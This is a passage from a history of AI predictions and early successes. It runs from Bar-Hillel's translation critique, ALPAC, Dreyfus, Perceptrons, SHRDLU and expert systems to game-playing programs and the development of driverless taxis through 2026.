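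Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is a child's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Any reader picks the enclosure, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no grammar or dictionary supplies this fact. Looking at the neighbouring words does not help either. A program that chose the writing instrument whenever it found "inkstand" nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

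Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because it would require a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know have no end. Someone who sees eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and no one had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

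Masterman (1959), who ran a translation research group in Cambridge, replied that researchers should collect Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences, find what they had in common and deal with that. She also aimed lower, at fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic". Her reply was sensible, given that Bar-Hillel could always invent another sentence, but it did not explain where the knowledge would come from.

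Bar-Hillel used arithmetic to show how partial success can mislead. Combining the dictionary's alternatives for each word of a 20-word Russian sentence might give a few tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain. The program seems to have done more than 99% of the job, but the four remaining words are the ones on which its rules failed. He used earlier researchers' phrase, the "80% fallacy", for the assumption that the last fifth of a task will take a quarter of the effort already spent, when it may take many times that effort.

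Bar-Hillel was right about why the programs of 1960 failed, but he also wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" in the story. Language models now do so routinely. He had assumed that people would have to enter the facts one by one, and his pessimism was reasonable given that assumption. The models instead learned from enormous amounts of text.

### The verdict on translation

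In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, to advise the government agencies funding translation research. ALPAC's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. When Georgetown's project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected translations cost more than ordinary human translations and took slightly longer.

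The committee cited an experiment that compared readers of machine and human translations of the same Russian documents. Readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After an editor corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower. Readers could usually work out what the machine's text meant, but it was painful to read and sometimes wrong.

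ALPAC also printed recent output beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The old program had produced "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." Ten years later, one system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" in an article on space biology, and others printed "onion/bow" for a Russian word that can mean either. The old samples were easier to read than the new ones, and the committee called such early translations "deceptively encouraging".

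Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison between the 1954 program and four later systems a major flaw. That program handled only sentences its designers had prepared for it, while the later systems faced text that nobody had adapted for them, and two of the four were still prototypes. The comparison is therefore unfair as a measure of ten years' progress, but it shows very well how much the 1954 demonstration depended on the choice of sentences. Pierce drew the same lesson when he asked for money for basic research on language. He wrote that work with miniature models had "proved seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appeared only once the grammar and dictionary passed a certain size.

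Much of the committee's case concerned the supply and price of translation, not what machines could do. It found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine output, while outside contractors charged $33. The committee's conclusion therefore combined a technical forecast with a judgement that the government did not need machine translation.

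According to Hutchins, the verdict ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though some work continued after 1966. He also notes that the committee's famous figure of $20 million for past spending included computer equipment and other items, and that the sum for translation research was probably nearer $12 million or $13 million. Peter Toma owned one of the companies whose output ALPAC printed, and his later system, SYSTRAN, went into service with the US Air Force in 1970. It still used hand-written rules and its output was rough, but analysts who wanted the gist of a Russian article found it useful. ALPAC was therefore wrong about useful translation within four years, although its judgement of high-quality translation held for decades.

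### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel's complaint applies well beyond translation. It describes the first-step fallacy, which is treating a limited early success as the first step on a continuous path to the full goal, without evidence that the path continues. Dreyfus made this idea the centre of his 1965 attack on the field and later credited it to Bar-Hillel.

Dreyfus found the same sequence in game-playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers had an early, dramatic success with simple tasks, or did poor work on complex ones, and then met diminishing returns and disappointment. He conceded that pattern recognition had no simple early success. He scorned a 1963 anthology whose editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He wrote that the first man to climb a tree could, by that standard, claim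 progress toward flight to the moon.

If all intelligent activities lie on one continuum and differ only in complexity, then success at any of them is a partial success at the whole. Dreyfus rejected this premise. He divided intelligent activities into four kinds and made a separate forecast for each.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Looking words up in a dictionary, trial and error in a maze | Programmable |
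| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, proofs for which a mechanical procedure exists | Programmable, with further progress likely |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs for which no such procedure exists | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising varied patterns | Out of reach |

He thought people handled the harder kinds using abilities that computers lacked. They notice things at the edge of attention, separate the essential from the inessential, and tolerate ambiguity until they need to resolve it. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally the deciding factor is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that checked a fixed list would sometimes miss the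 deciding factor.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, was furious. He accused Dreyfus of relying almost entirely on the field's earliest papers and then complaining that nothing had happened since. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of 1965, which was true, though he had plainly presented their weakness as a sign of how later programs would perform.

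Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about reading machines. Dreyfus had collected forecasts of a device that could read ordinary print, one for 1959 at the latest and another for about 1964, and noted with satisfaction that it still seemed far off. Papert replied in 1968 that one could buy several dozen kinds. He thought the main difficulty had always been making one that read more cheaply than a typist could copy.

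Papert's best point was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation used no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus also wrote, incorrectly, that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. At seven moves per position and a microsecond per line, this would take about 2,500 years.

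Papert also thought it perverse to attach any importance to the failures of very small experiments. He believed that intelligence came from large amounts of knowledge, so nobody should expect one programmer with limited computer time to produce much of it. That is a fair defence, but by the same reasoning, the successes of such experiments are too small to support a forecast, and Simon had based his ten-year predictions on experiments of this kind.

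Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 paper to be poor, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly responded to the paper and often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus's loss to a chess program in 1967 does not change this conclusion, because no program was world champion by the end of that year, and the programs of the time did fail at ambiguity and context in much the way he described.

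Dreyfus overreached when he extended his criticism from those methods to digital computers themselves. He wrote that progress on non-formal and complex formal problems "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser reads such remarks charitably, as loosely worded claims about digital computers programmed in the style of the day. Some passages support that reading, but Dreyfus ended by recommending work on "non-digital automata" in the long run, which is hard to read as a remark about programming style. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but dismissed the possibility because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. Digital computers have since mastered tasks of all four kinds, although nobody has found the brain's equations.

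### One layer and two

The year after Papert replied to Dreyfus, he and Minsky published a sceptical work of their own. *Perceptrons* examined what Rosenblatt's learning machines could and could not compute and, unlike most criticism of the time, included proofs.

The smallest example is exclusive or, usually written XOR. A unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and it should fire when exactly one of them is on. It multiplies them by weights a and b and fires if ax + by is greater than a threshold t. This gives four conditions:

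- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so t is at least 0.
- With only x on, the unit must fire, so a is greater than t.
- With only y on, the unit must fire, so b is greater than t.
- With both on, the unit must stay silent, so a + b is at most t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t, which breaks the last condition. So no choice of weights will work, however long the perceptron trains.

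The main results in Minsky and Papert's book were about larger pictures. They studied perceptrons that apply adjustable weights to the outputs of fixed detectors, each connected to only some of the picture's cells. A perceptron can tell whether the number of dark cells is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the cells. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors connected to more and more cells as the picture grows. These proofs showed, without years of experiments, that success on a small picture doesn't guarantee success on a large one.

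None of this showed that networks with more layers would fail. Two layers are enough for XOR. In the first layer, one unit ("either") fires if at least one input is on, and another ("both") fires if both are. The output unit subtracts the "both" signal from the "either" signal and fires if the result exceeds 0.5, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Such networks were hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule can correct the weights that feed directly into the output, but it can't identify which weight in an earlier layer caused a mistake.

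Minsky and Papert's intuition was that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and they invited others to confirm or reject this. Readers seem to have remembered the theorems and the intuition as one result. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook's history of the field, quoted by Muehlhauser, that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". A practical way to train the earlier layers became widely known in 1986, and many-layered networks later succeeded where most other methods had not. Minsky and Papert's proofs still stand, but their intuition about many layers was one of the more damaging mistakes that sceptics have made about AI.

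### A table of blocks

Researchers at MIT were working on what Minsky and Papert called micro-worlds, settings so simple that a program could have complete information about them. The most admired result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970. It displayed a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a simulated arm that could move them. Users typed requests and questions in ordinary English.

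If a user asks SHRDLU to put the small pyramid on the green cube, the grammar component finds a verb and two objects. The definition of each word is a small program, so "the small pyramid" becomes a search through the list of objects for something that is both small and a pyramid. The word "the" requires the search to end with a single object. If two objects match and the earlier conversation does not settle the choice, SHRDLU replies that it does not understand which one the user means. The verb becomes a goal. If something is already on the green cube, clearing the cube becomes a further goal, which the program handles first. SHRDLU records its goals, so it can also answer when the user asks why it moved a particular block.

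SHRDLU could even use facts about the world to interpret a sentence, a version of what Bar-Hillel had thought impossible. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go in the box, or that the block is already in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The program checked which description matched the objects on the table. People understandably found this exciting.

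SHRDLU worked from a list of every object in its world, with each object's shape, size, colour and position, and treated anything not on the list as nonexistent. No such list exists outside a micro-world. A user could tell SHRDLU that they owned certain blocks, and it would then answer correctly when asked whether they owned the box. But the program stored ownership only as a label on a block. It had no information about buying, lending or theft, and defining each of these would have required still other concepts that were missing from its blocks world.

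Winograd saw the difficulty himself. He gave the example of city councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program would need to know something about councils and protests to tell which group is meant, and adding more blocks to its world would not provide that knowledge. Winograd later gave up the approach and became one of its critics.

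Muehlhauser relays Danny Hillis's recollection that the mood at MIT changed too. Hillis visited the laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were looking harder. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled. Language programs can now discuss blocks, councils and theft, but they learned to do so from text, and almost nothing in them comes from SHRDLU's definitions.

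### Lighthill and his critics

A British survey of AI in 1973 was harsher. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, had commissioned it from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no stake in AI. Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw value in automating particular industrial and scientific tasks and in using computers to study the brain, though both had achieved less than their supporters had promised. He saw little value in the work meant to connect them, such as building general-purpose robots. He named combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments, and observed that programs did best when people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

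The council published replies alongside Lighthill's survey, and the BBC televised a debate. Donald Michie, whose group in Edinburgh was building a robot that assembled toys from a heap of parts, defended the general work that Lighthill wanted to cut. John McCarthy, at Stanford, objected that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose, which was to study intelligent methods in their own right, whether in brains or in machines. He also pointed out that researchers had been working on combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

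McCarthy did complain, however, that many of his colleagues suffered from what he called the "Look, Ma, no hands" disease. They got a computer to do something for the first time and announced it, without working out which method had made the success possible. This criticism seems more useful than Lighthill's because it explains why so many demonstrations were no help in predicting what would come next.

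Lighthill's survey gave the British government grounds for ending support for AI at all but two universities. Many histories date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations, from about this time. But the historians Muehlhauser consulted disagree, and one of them, Nils Nilsson, calls the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". They agree more that expectations had fallen. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the largest group expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022, and their forecast proved the most accurate. The 1972 survey did not measure respondents' confidence, and Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005.

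### Expert systems

The next wave of programs, called expert systems, took roughly the approach that Lighthill had said worked. Each contained rules that its builders had drawn from specialists in one narrow subject. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule, slightly simplified, was that if bacteria have infected the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are bacteroides.

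MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as that the organism was bacteroides. It looked for rules with that conclusion, then tried to establish each of their conditions from other rules or the doctor's answers. When two rules supported the same conclusion, it combined their strengths. If the first had a strength of 0.7 and the second 0.4, the second closed four-tenths of the remaining 0.3 gap to certainty, which gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

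MYCIN then did well in an unusually careful test, which Stanford researchers reported in 1979. They collected treatment recommendations for ten meningitis cases from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside specialists judged the recommendations without knowing which came from the computer. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65% of their ratings, while the five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

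Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. A consultation meant typing answers to a long series of questions, and the program was not connected to the patient's records. It also lacked ordinary knowledge that no doctor would think of mentioning. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if someone told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of the disease first. MYCIN's rules covered organisms and drugs but did not account for death. Engineers called this problem brittleness, meaning that a program performs like a specialist within its rules but fails absurdly just beyond them. The ten meningitis cases used to test MYCIN could not reveal this weakness because its rules covered all of them.

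R1, later called XCON, had a more routine job and was much more successful. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose customers ordered computers as long lists of parts that had to fit together. R1 worked forwards from the order. Under a typical rule, if the current task was to place circuit boards and a board had no slot, R1 put it in a free slot with enough power. After each step, the program checked its rules against the new state of the order. McDermott had arranged the tasks so that R1 almost never had to undo a decision, and so it avoided the explosion of alternatives.

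By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook account Muehlhauser quotes. DuPont had about 100 expert systems in use and put its savings at $10 million a year. DEC's catalogue was in a way as closed a world as SHRDLU's table, but it existed outside the laboratory and DEC needed to manage it. As DEC kept introducing new products, though, R1 grew from hundreds of rules to thousands, and the company needed a permanent staff to keep them consistent.

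In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason with logic and, its planners hoped, converse and translate. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The Japanese project produced some fast parallel computers but ended in 1992 far short of its broader aims.

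Apart from the Fifth Generation's more ambitious goals, the forecasts of these years were mostly commercial and narrow. Muehlhauser knows of only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computer power rather than on expert systems. Typical promises were that expert systems would save firms money, or that a program combining the knowledge of several medical specialists would be better than any one doctor. DEC and DuPont did save money within a few years, but expert systems did not fulfill the medical promise.

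Many senior researchers were uneasy even during the boom. In 1982 *Fortune* magazine warned about the first-step fallacy by name. Two years later, it reported that Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale thought expert systems rested largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Also in 1984, Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher who had not worked on R1, opened a panel discussion by warning that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter". The market declined about three years later. Ordinary workstations had become as fast as the expensive specialised computers that ran many expert systems, and customers stopped buying the specialised ones. Other customers found that their rules cost more to maintain than they saved. Many rule-based programs stayed in use, checking loans and insurance claims, but the companies that ran them mostly stopped calling them artificial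 intelligence.

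## Games and driving, 1979 to 2026

While companies bought and then abandoned expert systems, a smaller group of researchers kept working on games. Between 1979 and 2019 their programs beat champions at backgammon, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go and the video game Dota 2, and each time somebody predicted that much more would follow. Self-driving vehicles had a similar series of public successes from the 1980s onward. Wins at games were easy to verify, but a win was sometimes weak evidence of how well a program played even that game.

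### Backgammon and its dice

On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, the program BKG 9.8 beat the backgammon world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1 and won $5,000. It was the first machine to beat a reigning world champion at a recognised intellectual game. Berliner (1980) acknowledged in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* that the result proved little. Villa was the better player, made no serious errors and had somewhat worse dice, while the program made at least eight doubtful or bad moves. A good intermediate player would win a match this short about a third of the time.

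BKG did almost no searching. Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and each throw allows about 20 moves, so looking one half-move further multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Berliner focused instead on judging positions, using a formula that added up features such as how well a player was blocking the opponent. Earlier versions had switched abruptly between sets of weights when the game changed phase, and the program made bad moves that kept it on the favourable side of the boundary. Letting the weights change smoothly fixed this. Berliner expected to go on adding knowledge by hand until a program set new standards of play.

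A program did set new standards, but it learned most of what it knew. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that improved through self-play, which means that the same network chose the moves for both sides. The difficulty with learning this way is that the result arrives only at the end, and nothing in it identifies the moves that deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning gets round this by comparing each estimate with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 52% chance of winning, and one move later a 62% chance. The earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program adjusts the weights to raise it. In symbols, the change in the weights after move t is

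α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (the sum, over every position k up to t, of λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Yₖ)

Here Y is the estimate, α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and ∇Yₖ measures how each weight affects the estimate for position k. λ sets how much of the correction applies to earlier positions. If λ is 0.7, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of it, and the one before that gets 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

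The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Versions that also used hand-designed features played better still. In 1991 one of them lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games, and experts began to copy some of its opening moves. Machines therefore took more than a decade after first beating the champion to play reliably at that level.

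Tesauro doubted that chess or Go would be as easy as backgammon. The dice kept putting the network in unfamiliar positions, whereas in a game without dice a program may play the same few kinds of game over and over. Backgammon pieces mostly move forward, so even random play ends with a result to learn from. Simple advice such as "avoid leaving a piece on its own" is already enough to beat a beginner, and the network could learn that first. In chess, a piece's value depends much more on where the other pieces are.

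Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much the game itself mattered by training a player without temporal-difference learning. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, made a copy with small random changes and had the two play a few games. If the copy won nearly all of them, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. It was much weaker than TD-Gammon, but a method this crude would fail at most problems of that size, so much of the success was apparently due to backgammon itself. Hao Wang had tested the Logic Theorist's success in a similar way in 1960, and such tests remain a good way to find out whether an impressive result comes from the method or the task.

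### Chess and the predictable champion

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. It ran on 30 processors and 480 chips designed only for chess (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search every line about 12 half-moves deep, and it followed forcing sequences much further. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimated that Kasparov examined two positions a second.

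Deep Blue's evaluation of positions mattered as well as its speed. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. For example, a rook is usually worth less behind its own pawn, but Deep Blue restored about half of the lost value if the pawn could clear the way by capturing something. This refinement was critical in the second game. People set most of the weights by hand. In one of the few cases where the team used an automatic tool, the results showed that the hand-set values for the pawns sheltering a king were all too low.

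Russell and Norvig had forecast the year correctly by extending a line of ratings. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, shows ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. Combinatorial explosion helps explain the straight line. With good pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six, and computers got faster by a roughly constant factor every few years, so programs gained search depth at a steady rate. Moravec's figure of a ten-millionfold increase in the lines searched corresponds to about nine extra half-moves. The regularity continued after 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never made a jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress.

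An expert without a trend line could still be badly wrong. McDermott (1997) admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue* to telling a class after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Kasparov had won that match 4–2, but the score was level after four games. But Deep Blue's 1997 win somewhat overstated its strength, as BKG's had. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the highest machine rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006.

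Almost nothing in Deep Blue was useful for other tasks. Its chips could only play chess, and its 8,000 features concerned kings, rooks and pawns. McDermott observed that it could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up. He thought its problem was that it did only one thing. He rejected the popular argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched "blindly", since the workings of any intelligent machine would look just as blind from close up.

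John McCarthy thought the race for the world chess title had also wasted chess as a subject of research. Researchers liked to call chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, but in *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that they had acted like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. Early programs had tried to pick out promising moves and reason by analogy, as people do, but raw speed won more tournaments. People also divide a position into parts, whereas chess programs considered it only as a whole. McCarthy argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play nearly as well as before and the programs would play badly. He thought a machine could not play Go well without dividing the board into parts, and nobody knew how to make one do it. In the summer of 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer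 beat the best Go players, but one did so 19 years later.

### Watson after the quiz show

IBM next chose *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants hear a clue and name the thing it describes. In 2007, the company's question-answering software was stuck at 14% precision, meaning that only 14% of its answers were right (Computing Community Consortium, 2011). Ken Jennings, the best human player, had answered 62% of the clues during his winning streak and got 92% of those answers right. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, writes that it took almost four years of work before the new system, Watson, beat Jennings and Brad Rutter in January 2011. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and ran many separate checks on each, such as whether the dates fitted. It combined the results into a confidence score and pressed the buzzer only when the score was high enough.

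*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) had named health care among the hoped-for uses. The day after the broadcast, IBM advertised that it was exploring ways to apply Watson to medicine, finance and law, though Ferrucci was warning colleagues at the time, according to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (2021). Watson for Oncology, the best-known medical product, recommended cancer treatments. After nearly six years of development, its advice was still based entirely on what human trainers had told it about which patients should get which treatment, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM's executives replied that the product was in its infancy and improving rapidly. In January 2022 the company agreed to sell most of its health data business.

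If people were supplying the recommendations for cancer patients, the product shared the quiz program's name but hardly any of its method, and the television win was no evidence either way about how well the product would work. The two tasks also differ, though this matters less. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which somebody has usually written down, and IBM had many thousands of old clues with answers to practise on. A cancer patient's notes are incomplete, there is no answer key, and doctors may disagree about the treatment even afterwards.

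### From Atari to StarCraft

The next successes came from reinforcement learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, in which a program learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. DeepMind, a London company, applied it to old Atari video games. Its network took in the last four screen images and estimated how many points would follow each joystick action. After every action, the program compared its estimate with the points it had just scored plus 0.99 times its highest estimate for the next screen. If it had estimated 5 points, then scored 1 and estimated 6 more, it raised the first estimate, because 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94.

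AlphaGo added search, guided by two neural networks. DeepMind trained the first on 30 million positions from human games to predict an expert's next move, then improved it through self-play. It trained the second to estimate who was winning. The first network's predictions kept the search small even though Go can offer up to 361 moves. AlphaZero learned without human games. For each move in self-play, it tried several hundred continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. DeepMind trained the network to imitate those choices and to predict the final result. As the network improved, so did the searches, which then provided better training examples.

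OpenAI and DeepMind then turned to video games in which players cannot see the whole map and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five in Dota 2 and trained for ten months, playing the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, learned first from human games and then in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to exploit the others' weaknesses. The league prevented a problem with self-play that Pollack and Blair had discussed, in which programs cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock, paper, scissors, without improving.

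| System | Main result | What people took it to show | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent, 2015 | At least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games | One design can learn many tasks from raw images | It needed fresh training for each game and scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, 4–1 | Learning can supply what players call intuition | It played only Go |
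| AlphaZero, 2017 | Beat the leading programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | A program can do without human examples | It needed exact rules and a separate network for each game |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 | Known methods can handle long games with enough computation | It played with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players | Learning works in games of hidden information and long plans | The best professionals could still beat it |

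TD-Gammon is the clearest case of an early toy-domain success that predicted later capabilities, in this case AlphaZero's. At chess, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, about one two-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, because it judged each position much better. Its designers also added random noise to its choice of moves in training, as Tesauro had suggested for games without dice. TD-Gammon's method needed better networks, a search to guide it and far more computation, so the later success took about 25 years to arrive. McCarthy's belief about Go also proved wrong, since nobody programmed AlphaGo to divide up the board.

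None of these agents worked outside its game. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in the Atari game *Breakout* a little higher up the screen, and an agent that had mastered the original game could hardly play. But the methods used to train such agents were later applied to language models. OpenAI had trained its Dota agents with the algorithm proximal policy optimisation, which changes a network's behaviour in small steps towards whatever earns more reward. In 2022 the company used the same algorithm to train language models, with rewards based on people's preferences between answers. Since 2024 developers have also rewarded language models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

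But reinforcement learning could do this only because the language models had already learned a great deal from text. A network with random weights would never write a good essay by chance and earn a reward for it, just as the Atari agent never happened to make the long series of correct moves that earns the first points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It was right to conclude from AlphaGo in 2016 that reinforcement learning would matter, but wrong to expect more and harder games to lead to general ability, because reinforcement learning was only one of the things needed.

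The game forecasts had a mixed record. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the answers of 352 AI researchers in 2016 with events up to 2023. Their median date for AI to beat the best players was 2020 for both StarCraft and *Angry Birds*, a children's game about knocking down towers, but AI had done neither by 2023. They also expected that by about 2024 a program could beat the best Go players after 50,000 practice games, roughly what a professional plays in a lifetime. That had not happened by 2023 either, and AlphaZero had needed millions of games. Some of these misses are poor evidence that the tasks were hard, because DeepMind's matches against human StarCraft players ended in 2019 and few laboratories ever cared much about *Angry Birds*.

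### From one drive to a taxi service

In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of motorway at 90 kilometres an hour (Brooks 2017). In July 1995, a Carnegie Mellon minivan crossed the United States. Its computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the way, and the two researchers on board worked the accelerator and the brake. Brooks describes the trip as hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, which is wrong about the pedals.

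The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, then organised three races for vehicles with nobody inside.

| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None. The best vehicle covered a little over 7 miles. |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours. |
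| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a disused air base | 11 | 6. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. |

The longest distance driven grew about 18-fold in 19 months, and two years later the vehicles were merging and giving way among other cars. Some careful sceptics had not expected this. In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is hard to reduce to rules, and vehicles were making such turns in the 2007 race. But DARPA held that race on an air base with no pedestrians, cyclists or bad weather, and the vehicles had to perform for only a few hours.

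Google hired several leading members of the race teams and began its own project in 2009. By the middle of the next decade, forecasters had settled on 2020 as the year self-driving cars would arrive. *The Guardian* predicted in 2015 that people would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million within a year. Mitchell cites these predictions and correctly notes that none came true. In October 2020, however, Google's former project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a taxi service with no one in the driver's seat to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

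Waymo reported in February 2026 that its service had grown to more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and that it had provided 15 million rides during 2025. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week by the autumn of 2025, mostly in Chinese cities. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Most of the world's cars still need a driver. The first public service came about 13 years after the 2007 race and 25 years after the minivan's crossing. The method is only partly the same, since networks trained on huge amounts of driving data have replaced much of what programmers once wrote by hand.

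### Rare events and required reliability

Developers spent most of the years between the races and the taxis working on rare situations. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every million miles. A test programme of 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of never meeting it, but a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, will meet it about 50 times a year. There are a great many such situations, and nobody has listed most of them.

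In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the taxi business in 2024. In 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that cars stood blocking intersections.

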